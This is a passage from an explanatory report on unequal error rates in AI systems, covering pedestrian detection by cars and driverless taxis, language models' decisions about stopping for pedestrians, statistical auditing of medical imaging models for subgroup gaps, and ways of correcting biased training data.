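The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of trials and the Mazda in 88%. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in all but one trial, so the clothing doesn't make detection impossible. In that one trial, which used reflective strips, the Subaru still slowed by 82%.

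The reflective strips were on the dummy's limbs and joints, in a pattern similar to that on road workers' clothing. Such strips help drivers recognise a moving person, but the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down for the dummy wearing them. Kidd suggests that the moving strips confused the sensors, though the cause is unknown. People in reflective clothing may also be rare in the manufacturers' training images, but these tests could not check this.

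The motoring organisation AAA tested four newer cars at the same speed, with five runs in each condition. At night, the cars avoided an adult dummy in ordinary clothing in 12 of 20 runs, according to AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The 2019 versions of the same models had hit the dummy every time.

High-visibility work clothing had mixed effects at night. A 2024 Honda Accord avoided the dummy in two of five runs when the dummy wore ordinary clothing, but did not react at all when it wore work clothing. A Chevrolet Malibu avoided the dummy once in ordinary clothing and three times in work clothing, and a Toyota Camry avoided it every time in both outfits. With only five runs each, the changes for the Accord and the Malibu could be due to chance, but the Accord's result is consistent with the earlier Honda CR-V result.

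AAA's results also show how a late detection leads to a collision. By day, the Accord warned the driver when the dummy was 17 to 18 metres away, and it always stopped in time. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothing, it gave no warning in two runs and warned at 7 to 11 metres in the other three. In the run with the latest warning, it braked but still hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. Neither study used a child-sized dummy, so neither shows whether the delay is longer for children.

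### Driverless taxis and children

The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* summarises an investigation by the news site The Intercept into Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. According to internal documents, Cruise knew its cars had trouble detecting children but kept operating them. In one test drive, the software recognised a child-sized dummy but the car still hit it at 28 mph (45 km/h), so that collision was not a simple missed detection. Cruise told The Intercept that it gave children the highest safety priority and that no vehicle could have zero risk of collision.

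Outsiders had little data to check this against. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians, it wrote that the total number of relevant incidents was unknown. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* says one of the main reasons was that the public had no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous cars.

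In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The taxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before hitting the child, who reported minor injuries. Waymo said its system had detected the child and slowed the car (The Washington Times, 2026).

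The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. NHTSA (2026), which opened its own investigation, notes that it was school drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. A more accurate camera-based detector can't find a completely hidden child, but a car can slow down where children are likely to appear. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph.

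People can also disagree about how close a car came to a collision. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk in August 2026 and a Waymo taxi stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her. Her father said the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo said it would not have hit her.

Finding out whether driverless cars hit children at a higher rate than adults requires the number of collisions with each group and the number of times the cars encountered someone from that group, so individual incidents aren't enough. If a fleet hit 3 children and 12 adults in 1 million encounters with children and 12 million with adults, its collision rate would be three times as high for children, even though it hit more adults.

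Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but a report can omit both the injured person's traits and the number of similar encounters. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from July 2026. A human-driven car hit a cyclist in Miami Beach, and the bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo. The report describes the cyclist's injuries as serious but does not give the cyclist's age, sex, skin tone or disability status. Reports like this can't be used to compare collision rates between groups defined by those traits.

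### Wheelchair users

Disability campaigners fear that driverless cars will fail to recognise some people. Uber began a trial with 15 autonomous cars in London in September 2026, with safety drivers on board. The artist and programmer Joseph Wilk says in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'* (Giles, 2026) that the software often misclassifies wheelchairs as bicycles. Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University, also questions how well the cars recognise wheelchairs. Neither Wilk nor Williams gives an error rate.

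Their concern is plausible because nuScenes leaves out wheelchairs and EuroCity labels wheelchair users as riders. A detector trained on EuroCity's labels could put wheelchair users in the same class as cyclists and still be correct under the dataset's rules.

A car that classifies a wheelchair as a bicycle can still avoid it if the software predicts the right path. But the software may predict that the wheelchair will continue along the lane when its user is crossing the road, as Uber's software did with the woman in Tempe. Keeping a record of an object's earlier positions reduces this risk. A useful test would therefore measure errors in the predicted paths of wheelchair users as well as missed detections.

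Giles notes that companies developing or planning to use driverless taxis point to the benefits for disabled passengers, including blind people. Rensa Gaunt of the campaign group Inclusion London agrees that such taxis could help people whom drivers now refuse to carry because of their guide dogs. But benefits to passengers don't address the concern about pedestrians.

### Deciding whether to stop

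Some researchers use general-purpose language models to make driving decisions, which adds another step at which a car could treat groups differently. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models would stop for pedestrians. In their main test, they told the model in writing that someone was trying to cross, so the test measured decisions rather than detection.

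The team prepared 3,157 descriptions of real street scenes and made versions that differed only in the pedestrian's stated traits, such as sex, ethnicity or disability. Three of the four models chose to stop almost every time for most groups. The fourth, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians whose sex was not given and 61% of those described as female. All four models stopped less often for pedestrians described as paralysed, and Qwen-3 stopped for only 10% of them. The scenes came from images of people who did begin to cross, although a model might infer that a paralysed person is unlikely to step into the road.

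The researchers also gave street photographs to four models that can process images. They kept only the scenes where a model's earlier answers were that the pedestrian intended to cross and that the car needed to stop. When they asked whether the car should stop, the models' median rates of yes answers ranged from 1% to 30%. Models with answers this inconsistent are unfit to drive, regardless of their bias.

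One of these models, Qwen-2.5-VL, answered that the car should stop for 7% of the people it classified as having light skin and none of those it classified as having dark skin. This doesn't prove that skin tone caused the difference, because the photographs also differed in other ways. In a dark image, for example, a model might be more likely both to classify a person's skin as darker and to answer that the car need not stop.

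All but one of the models were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers tested none of them in a moving car. Yoldas and colleagues suggest removing personal traits from the information a model uses, because on average the models stopped more often when those traits were missing or unclear. Removing every trait could also have a drawback, since a car may need to give a blind or elderly pedestrian more time to cross.

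## Auditing datasets and models for unequal errors

A hospital that plans to buy a chest X-ray network needs to know how often the network fails for different groups of the hospital's own patients. Results from other networks don't show this, so someone has to audit the network itself. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that both developers and hospitals can follow. Auditors first define what the system is for and what harm it could do. They then list the ways it could fail, collect test data and documents, run the tests, and decide what to do about the results.

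Auditors can't test every possible failure, so they rank the failures. Auditors of software that detects hip fractures scored each failure from 1 to 4 for both severity (4 meant possible injury or death) and frequency (4 meant several times a day). The combined score shows which risks to examine first, but it doesn't measure whether the system is safe.

A hospital can run most of the tests without the network's parameters, as long as the developer lets it submit new images and see the results. It has less need for the training images, because a network can make almost no errors on them and still fail on new patients.

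### Choosing the error rate, groups, labels and threshold

The error rate to compare across groups depends on the harm each error causes. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) works through several hospital models that use patient records, including one that predicts which patients will soon need to return to hospital. A patient it misses goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mainly wastes nurses' time, so the audit should compare miss rates. A false alarm from a model that predicts death in hospital is more serious, because it could lead doctors to discuss the aims of treatment with a family too early. An audit of a pedestrian detector can measure the miss rate only for people close enough for the car to hit.

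Auditors can take some groups, such as age and sex, from patient records. They need knowledge of the task to identify others, such as scanner type or whether a patient with a collapsed lung already has a chest drain, and they often have to label these themselves. They also need to check intersections, where people belong to several groups at once. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in White men and Black women, and 30% in White women and Black men. If the four groups have equal numbers of cases, the miss rate is 20% for men, women, Black patients and White patients, so the difference appears only when auditors check sex and race together.

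The labels should come from a source independent of the model. This is difficult once a hospital uses the model, because doctors follow up positive results more often than negative ones. Suppose a skin classifier flags 70 of 100 cancers, and doctors biopsy every flagged lesion but only a fifth of the others. They find 6 of the 30 missed cancers, so the miss rate appears to be 8% (6 of 76) instead of 30%. In a group where doctors biopsy half of the unflagged lesions, the same classifier would appear to miss 18% (15 of 85). Following up a random sample of unflagged patients in each group would avoid this false gap.

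Auditors should fix the threshold before they see any group's results, or they could pick one that hides a gap. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes how Glocker and colleagues compared a foundation model with an ordinary network, using thresholds that gave each a 20% false alarm rate overall. That makes the two networks comparable, but a hospital that will accept only a 5% false alarm rate should audit at that rate. Physics World's *AI algorithms in radiology* reports that Paul Yi and colleagues want researchers and software vendors to state their thresholds, because the gap between groups can depend on them.

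### How many cases an audit needs

A miss rate from a sample has a margin of error. For a miss rate *p* measured on *n* cases, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here *n* includes only people who have the disease, since only they can be missed cases. The table shows the formula's results for a measured miss rate of 30%, if 5% of the people in the group have the disease.

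| Sick people in the group | People to test | Margin of error | Likely range of the true miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 13 points | 17% to 43% |
| 120 | 2,400 | 8 points | 22% to 38% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 4 points | 26% to 34% |
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 2 points | 28% to 32% |

The gap between two groups' error rates is less certain than either rate, and the smaller group contributes most of the uncertainty. If a model misses 20% of 500 cases in group A and 30% of 50 cases in group B, the gap is 10 points with a margin of error of 13 points. The true gap could be anywhere from 23 points against B to 3 points in B's favour. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30%, an auditor needs about 290 cases in each group. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% requires about 1,090 in each group.

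The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model misses none of 10 cases, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss a case. The Wilson interval, a better method for small samples, gives a range from 0% to 28%. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies a different measure, how much a patient's prediction depends on the choice between equally good models, but simple intervals were also unreliable for small groups in its simulations. Auditors should also count patients rather than images.

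*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that an audit can easily miss a real gap in a small group. In its simulations, a planted gap of 15 points was statistically detectable in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 cases and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends treating a group without a significant gap as unresolved and reporting the smallest gap the test could have detected. If auditors can't get more data, they can combine similar groups or look for other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

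According to Roy and colleagues, an audit may find no gap because there is none, because the auditors tested the wrong features, or because the group was too small to reveal one. The reported result looks the same in all three cases.

### Testing many groups at once

Combining two sexes, four age bands, five racial groups and three types of insurance gives 120 groups. If an auditor tests them all, some will have high error rates by chance. Even when a model has no real gaps, testing 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing a gap, gives a 64% chance of at least one false result (1 − 0.95²⁰). This assumes independent tests, so overlapping groups would change the figure.

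The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, a gap counts as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, is below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false result below 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to find. In the earlier example, detecting a miss rate of 30% instead of 20% now requires about 550 cases per group, up from about 290.

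A less strict method, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced in 1995, limits the expected share of false results among the groups that the auditor flags. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*k*th smallest p-value ≤ (*k*/*m*) × accepted share of false flags,

then flags the *k* groups with the smallest p-values. Take five groups with p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, and an accepted share of 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three groups. Bonferroni would flag only the first. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) limits the same share of false flags with a different way of calculating the p-values.

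Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, set a stricter standard for certifying that a model works well enough for a group than for flagging the group as a concern. They tested a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, with data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, sex and age. They flagged groups whose false alarm rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of flags that were false to 10%. For certification, they calculate limits on performance gaps that hold for all groups at once, because wrongly certifying a model is worse than raising a false flag.

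Certification also gives developers a reason to collect more data, because they have to show that any gap is small, which is easier with a large test set. Passing a model whenever an auditor fails to find a significant gap would instead favor small test sets. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures based on statistical tests and reports experiments in which these measures rewarded collecting more data.

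### Examining the failures

After calculating the error rates, auditors compare the images behind the misses and false alarms with images that the system classified correctly. In the hip fracture audit, many of the errors involved abnormal bones or joints, such as bones deformed by Paget's disease. The auditors then labelled every hip with such an abnormality and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall.

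Liu and colleagues treat results like this as tentative until they are confirmed in a larger sample. This is especially important when auditors choose a group after seeing the errors, because any large set of errors will have something in common by chance. If the larger sample confirms the problem, the hospital can have a doctor assess those patients without the software, provided staff can recognise them in advance. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding some patients could create a two-tier service in which the excluded patients receive worse care.

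### G-AUDIT, a check before training

Auditing a dataset can reveal some problems before anyone trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-AUDIT, a method that ranks recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, by how likely a network is to use them as shortcuts. The journal *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2026, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

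A shortcut has to predict the label, and the network has to be able to recognise it in the image. G-AUDIT measures these two properties separately:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

detectability = H(attribute) − H(attribute | attribute predicted from the image).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a label *y* it is −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*), which is 0 when the label is certain and 1 for a fair coin toss. The vertical bar means "once you know". Both differences are forms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

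ICT&Health describes a dataset of skin images from two clinics. The clinics used different cameras, and one treated mainly high-risk patients. Suppose each clinic supplies half the images, and cancer appears in 40% of the first clinic's images and 10% of the second's. The entropy of the label is 0.81 bits for the whole dataset, but averages 0.72 bits within the two clinics. Knowing the clinic therefore reduces the entropy by 0.09 bits, which is the clinic's utility. G-AUDIT also rescales utility values so that 1 means perfect prediction, and corrects them for agreement by chance.

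To measure detectability, the method trains networks to predict the attribute from the image. The prediction for each image comes from a network trained on other images. A network could also predict the attribute from signs of the disease, such as predicting age from signs of cancer if cancer is more common in older patients. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train one set of networks on malignant images and another on benign ones.

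They applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, after leaving out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin type | 0.000 | 0.424 |

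Year and image size ranked as the greatest risks. They probably indicate which clinic or camera produced the image. The networks could predict an image's original size even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign images, a mark with a utility of only 0.05 would agree with the label about 63% of the time. To estimate how much harm such a mark could do, Drenkow and colleagues trained a classifier on images with an artificial, clearly visible mark of similar utility. The classifier's AUC fell by about 0.2 on test images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. Real test images would rarely be so unfavourable, so this drop is close to an upper limit.

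The scores can't separate shortcuts from useful information. Age has some utility and is a real risk factor for skin cancer, so a medical expert has to decide whether a model should use it. The score of zero for skin type means only that skin type didn't predict malignancy in these images. A classifier trained on them could still miss more cancers on dark skin because it had seen too few examples.

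G-AUDIT can only check recorded attributes. One of the two clinics often placed a ruler beside the lesion, and a classifier could learn to associate rulers with cancer. G-AUDIT would find this directly only if the dataset had a label for rulers. Roy and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own tool for diagnosing the cause of a gap. On synthetic patient records, the tool was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns to examine, it identified the cause in none of 48 cases and gave no warning that it had failed.

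### Searching for groups nobody has named

Auditors use subgroup discovery to look for groups for which a model performs poorly, without relying on recorded attributes. A program clusters similar images, and auditors compare the clusters' error rates. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on CheXpert Plus, a version of CheXpert with more information about each patient and image.

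They first trained a network on 178,684 X-rays to detect enlarged hearts. They then passed another 22,263 X-rays through CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on everyday images and captions, which turned each X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. A clustering program divided these X-rays into 15 groups, using both the CLIP numbers and the heart network's scores. It fits the groups so that each image is as probable as possible under

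Σ over groups of P(group) × P(appearance | group) × P(score | group)^γ,

where γ sets how much the network's score counts. The program didn't use the correct diagnoses. Finally, the team assigned 22,281 new X-rays to the 15 groups and calculated the error rates in each.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, and from 80% to 94% across 17 groups defined by recorded traits such as age, race and X-ray view. After a Bonferroni correction, 11 of the discovered groups and 8 of the recorded ones had significantly different accuracy from all images outside the group. The table shows four of the discovered groups.

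| Group | What its images have in common | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | High scores from the network | 98% | 2% | 0.67 |
| A10 | High scores, pacemakers, beam entering from the back | 77% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A0 | Men with a high body-mass index | 10% | 95% | 0.77 |
| A6 | Nothing identified | 22% | 96% | 0.82 |
| All test images | | 47% | 94% | 0.86 |

These gaps probably overstate the differences between kinds of patient. Because the clustering used the network's scores, it could group high-scoring images together, and such a group will have high sensitivity and low specificity whatever else the images have in common. This seems to have happened with A5. The network flagged almost every image in that group, and about 61% of them showed an enlarged heart, so its accuracy was also 61%. A5 was the only group whose AUC differed significantly from the rest, and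 that difference could partly reflect the group's narrow range of scores.

The results also depend on the threshold of 0.5, at which the network missed more than half of all enlarged hearts. A hospital would probably choose a lower threshold, which could change the gaps in sensitivity. Even so, the 10% sensitivity in heavier men is a useful warning, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors review such patients' X-rays themselves.

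### Deciding whether a discovered group is real

A clustering program set to produce 15 groups will do so even if the patients don't naturally fall into 15 groups, so Bissoto and colleagues checked their groups in several ways. They compared each group's recorded traits with those of all the other images and kept only differences that were statistically significant and reasonably large. X-ray view and medical devices explained many of the groups, while patient traits explained fewer. Some groups had no clear explanation. For example, A4 and A14 both contained many images with medical devices, but their sensitivities were 39% and 15%.

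The researchers recognised the pacemakers in A10 by inspecting the images. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the records alone would have been of little help. When the team retrained the network to do better on A10, its balanced accuracy on the images with pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is consistent with pacemakers being part of the problem, but with only 200 images the rise could be due to chance.

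In another check, the team added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to the X-rays, with both marks appearing more often on images of enlarged hearts. Without any information about the marks, the program separated images with neither mark, either one, or both, and revealed the resulting gaps in accuracy. An audit based only on the lines missed the larger gaps that the tag caused. The researchers deliberately made these marks strong, so real hidden features may be much harder to separate.

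Replacing CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a similar model trained on medical images, produced gaps of similar size but different groups. Four of the 15 new groups were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before, and another, made up of older patients, had a sensitivity of 17%. A group that appears with only one of the two models may still be real, but it needs more evidence. A stronger test would be to ask radiologists what a group's images have in common, have them look for that feature in X-rays from another hospital, and check whether the network's errors are also concentrated in the X-rays that have it.

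### When nobody recorded race or skin tone

Auditors often lack the records they need to compare groups. All five public X-ray datasets that Yang and colleagues used record age and sex, but only MIMIC and CheXpert record race. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* finds that validation studies of radiology products often leave out demographic details too.

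Even when a dataset records race, the entry may be blank for some patients. Yang and colleagues excluded those patients' images, a common choice that can distort the results. If staff record race less often for emergency patients, for example, the audit will leave out many of the sickest people.

*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* points out that broad categories can also hide gaps. If a model misses 10% of cases in four fifths of the people recorded as Asian and 35% in the rest, the miss rate for the whole category is 15%. Physics World reports Yi and colleagues' warning that ideas of race and ethnicity don't necessarily carry over between societies, and that people of mixed race may not fit a single category.

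For skin photographs, annotators can add skin tone labels afterwards, though their mistakes tend to make gaps look smaller. For X-rays, an auditor could use a network to predict the missing race labels, which networks can do very accurately. But the race predictor's mistakes might be more common on some images, such as those from portable scanners, where the diagnostic network may also make more errors, and this could create or hide a gap. Predicting race would also give patients a racial label they never agreed to provide.

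Subgroup discovery doesn't solve this problem. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the network detected 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients, compared with 47% overall. But it also gave false alarms for 11% of Black patients whose hearts were not enlarged, compared with 6% overall. None of the 15 groups that CLIP helped to find was clearly associated with Black patients, so an auditor without race records would probably have missed these differences.

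Recording race puts patients' privacy at risk, and Bissoto and colleagues note that privacy concerns can limit what dataset builders collect. The risk is greatest in the small groups that auditors most need to check. If only one woman over 80 in a test set belongs to a particular ethnic group, a table of miss rates by sex, age and ethnicity could reveal her diagnosis. A hospital can withhold results for groups that small, but then nobody can tell whether the model works for them. Hospitals that use the same model, threshold and labelling rules could instead combine their totals through a trusted auditor. Ten hospitals with 12 cases each from a group would give the auditor 120 cases without sharing any patient's record.

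## Correcting the training data

If an audit finds that a network misses disease more often in one group, the developer can collect more images of that group, give its existing images more weight, correct the labels or generate synthetic images. The right choice depends on the cause of the gap, such as too few images or wrong labels. For example, adding more X-rays of children won't help much if their labels are wrong.

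### Collecting images of specific groups

Before paying for new images, a developer can estimate how much they would help by training the network on subsets of the existing ones, each larger than the last. Suppose the miss rate for children is 40% with 250 children in the training set, 34% with 500 and 29% with 1,000. Each doubling removes about 15% of the misses, so another 1,000 children should lower the miss rate to about 25%. If the rates were 31%, 30% and 30% instead, more images of the same kind would do little, and the developer should look for another cause.

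Images added to the training data should show new patients and cover conditions, such as types of scanner, for which the data has too few images. Each source should supply images of both sick and healthy people. If a developer adds 500 photographs of dark skin from a cancer clinic and nearly all show cancer, the network can learn to treat dark skin, or traces of the clinic's camera, as a sign of cancer.

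Daneshjou and colleagues ran the clearest trial of this remedy on skin images. They retrained DeepDerm on Stanford's photographs, which closed its performance gap on dark skin, though perhaps not because of skin tone alone.

*PMMA* (2026) introduces more than 28,000 labelled images of pedestrians with mobility aids. Researchers filmed them in a parking lot at Polytechnique Montréal and divided the pedestrians into nine categories. But all the images come from three videos. At the camera's top speed of 15 images a second, 28,000 images amount to about half an hour of film, with far less variety than 28,000 separate street scenes.

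Targeted collection can increase a rare group's share of the training data. It can also correct a misleading disease rate if the developer recruits patients from outside the specialist clinics that distorted the rate. It can't correct biased labels if the same doctors or software label the new images.

### Resampling and reweighting

Reweighting multiplies each image's loss by a number, while resampling shows the network some images more often than others. Both give a rare group more influence without any new images. With *G* groups, the weight that makes them all count equally is

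weight = 1/(*G* × group's share of the images).

If a dataset has two groups and one makes up 10% of the images, each image from that group gets a weight of 5 and each of the others gets 0.56. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating balanced medical images, uses weights based on 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of images, and a gentler version based on 1/√*N*. In this example, the gentler weights would make each image from the smaller group count three times as much as one from the larger group, instead of nine times, so the smaller group would have a quarter of the total influence.

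FairGen calculates these weights for each combination of group and disease, which also changes the disease rates. In the earlier MIMIC example, "no finding" was more common among Black patients than White patients. Giving every combination equal weight would raise the share of "no finding" to 50% in both groups, so the difference in rates would no longer lead the network to give Black patients higher "no finding" scores. The developer would then have to recalibrate the scores, because far fewer than half of real patients have no finding. If the difference in disease rates is real, this method also discards useful information.

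Repeating a few images many times can lead the network to memorise them. If 1,000 of 10,000 training images come from the rare group, balanced resampling over 20 rounds of 10,000 draws shows the network each rare image about 100 times and each common image about 11 times. The network can then lower its loss by learning accidental details that identify an image but are unrelated to the disease, such as a hair across a mole. Its loss on the rare images approaches zero, though it still makes mistakes on new patients. Giving the rare images a large weight then no longer helps, because a loss near zero stays small even when multiplied by five.

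Unequal weights also make the average loss noisier. A common estimate of the effective number of images is

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights).

For the 10,000 images in this example, the result is 3,600.

The measured benefits are small. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), Ktena, Wiles and colleagues balanced a set of skin photographs by repeating images from rare groups. This improved performance but only slightly narrowed the gaps between groups. Reweighting can also make results worse for the larger group if the network has to use one rule for both groups, as balancing did in the earlier heart size example.

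Resampling and reweighting can correct a group's low influence on training, or differences in disease rates between groups. They can't add variety to the images, and they multiply the influence of wrong labels as well as correct ones.

### Replacing unreliable labels

A panel of experts can relabel images without seeing the original report or the patient's race or insurance. For the skin photographs in Ktena and colleagues' study, several experts each listed up to three diagnoses with a confidence score. Suppose one lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists ringworm and then eczema. A first choice counts as 1 and a second as ½, so the label becomes 50% eczema, 33% ringworm and 17% psoriasis. These percentages preserve the experts' doubt. Only five of more than 15,000 training images had a label of at least 90% melanoma.

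Panels help most when their members make different mistakes. If three doctors each miss 20% of cases independently, their majority vote misses about 10%, but if they all miss the same 20%, the vote does too. In the Stanford study, the dermatologists' majority vote missed most of the cancers on dark skin, so a panel looking at the same kind of photographs could reproduce the bias it is meant to remove.

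Later test results can reveal disease that every doctor missed in the image. A developer could match each skin photograph with a biopsy, or each chest X-ray with a CT scan taken soon afterwards, and replace the label if the test contradicts it. The time allowed between the image and the test should depend on the disease, since pneumonia can appear or clear up between an X-ray and a CT scan.

Relabelling only the patients who had a later test can create a new bias. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sick patients in each of two groups, A and B, are wrongly recorded as healthy, and doctors later order CT scans for half of these patients in A but only a tenth in B. After relabelling, 100 sick patients in A and 180 in B are still recorded as healthy. The labels are more accurate than before for both groups, but B's now have more errors than A's.

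Choosing which labels to check is also difficult. If a network has learned a group's labelling errors, its predictions will match many of the wrong labels. Developers will miss these errors if they check only the images where the prediction and the label differ, which is where many would start. Checking a random sample from each group avoids this.

Relabelling addresses annotation bias and any difference in recorded disease rates that the bias causes. It doesn't make a rare group more common or remove shortcuts such as chest drains.

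### Generating images of a chosen disease and group

Most recent generators of medical images are diffusion models, networks that learn to remove noise. During training, a program mixes each real image with random noise:

noisy image = √*a* × real image + √(1 − *a*) × noise,

where *a* is near 1 for a slightly noisy image and near 0 for almost pure noise. The network estimates the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and removes some of the estimated noise at each step until a clear image is left.

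Developers control the result with a condition, a description that the network receives along with the noisy image. Ktena and colleagues used numbers for the diagnosis and sometimes for a trait such as sex, with zeros for unknown values. Other generators use text, such as the patient's age, race and sex followed by the radiologist's summary. A technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the condition:

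estimate used = estimate without condition + *s* × (estimate with condition − estimate without condition).

Setting *s* above 1 produces examples that are more typical of the disease but usually less varied. That could be a drawback for a group in which the disease looks unusual.

Ktena and colleagues then trained classifiers to minimise

*α* × average loss on real images + (1 − *α*) × average loss on synthetic images,

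choosing the mix that worked best on validation images. They kept the original disease rates and, where the generator could control a trait, generated equal numbers for each group. The table gives the main improvements over their baseline networks. Apart from the gap between hospitals, all the changes are relative.

| Images | Synthetic share | Same source as training data | Outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
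| Tissue slides | 50% | Accuracy gap between hospitals fell by 20 or 30 points | Accuracy rose 48.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 100% | AUC gap between racial groups fell 31.7% | AUC rose 5.2%, gap between sexes fell 44.6% |
| Skin photographs | 75% | Sensitivity for cancer rose 27.3% | Sensitivity for cancer rose 63.5%, gap between sexes shrank 7.5-fold |

The paper gives two figures for the gap between hospitals. It also reports that accuracy at a new hospital rose 48.5% when synthetic images were combined with random colour changes. This figure overstates the value of the synthetic images, because accuracy rose only 3.2% compared with a network trained with colour changes alone.

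For the skin results, the researchers cut the training data to at most 100 images of the rarer sex. The outside images came from Australia, and the researchers had already trained the generator on unlabelled images from there, so the source was not entirely new to it. The outside datasets had no skin tone labels, so the study can't show whether the method helps people with dark skin at other clinics.

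In the chest X-ray test, both the generator and the classifier learned only from CheXpert, and the outside images came from ChestX-ray14. The generator received the diagnosis but not the patient's sex or race, so the smaller gaps did not come from deliberately balancing those traits. Ktena and colleagues suggest that synthetic images make a classifier rely less on shortcuts.

A generator can't supply facts about patients that were missing from all its training data. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that synthetic images can improve a classifier when the generator draws on outside information, such as unlabelled images from the hospital where the classifier will be used. That information is uncertain, though, and can introduce new biases.

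### Mixing compared with pretraining

Developers can also train a network on synthetic images first and on real ones afterwards. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) compared this with simply mixing the two kinds of image. They trained their generator, RoentGen-v2, on about 68,000 MIMIC X-rays and used it to produce 565,154 synthetic ones. The table gives the average AUC of classifiers trained with about 66,000 real images.

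| Test images | Real only | Mixed with synthetic | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Pretraining on synthetic images also narrowed the gap in underdiagnosis between the best- and worst-served combinations of sex and race, from 26.0 to 21.0 percentage points in MIMIC and from 12.3 to 9.9 in CheXpert. AUC gaps changed less consistently. The gap between combinations of sex and race in MIMIC stayed at 0.149, and the gap between combinations of sex and age in PadChest rose from 0.295 to 0.315.

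The team's prompts may explain part of the improvement in underdiagnosis. For each real report, the team requested an image for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups, which gave these groups nearly equal disease rates in the synthetic set. The team did not compare this set with one that kept the original mix of patients, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from balance and how much from training on more X-rays.

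The synthetic images also inherit faults from the real data, including any errors in the labels that software took from radiologists' reports. The generator may also exaggerate racial features. A separate network identified the requested race in 98% of generated test images, and the patient's race in 95% of real ones. The team then discarded images that failed this check, which could exaggerate the features further.

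### FairGen's results by group

Li, Zhang and colleagues build FairGen by further training Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, with the resampling described above and doctors' choices between pairs of images. For an older patient with dementia, for example, doctors preferred brain scans with visible shrinkage to ones that only looked old.

They also add a term to the loss that compares the generator's noise estimates for different classes:

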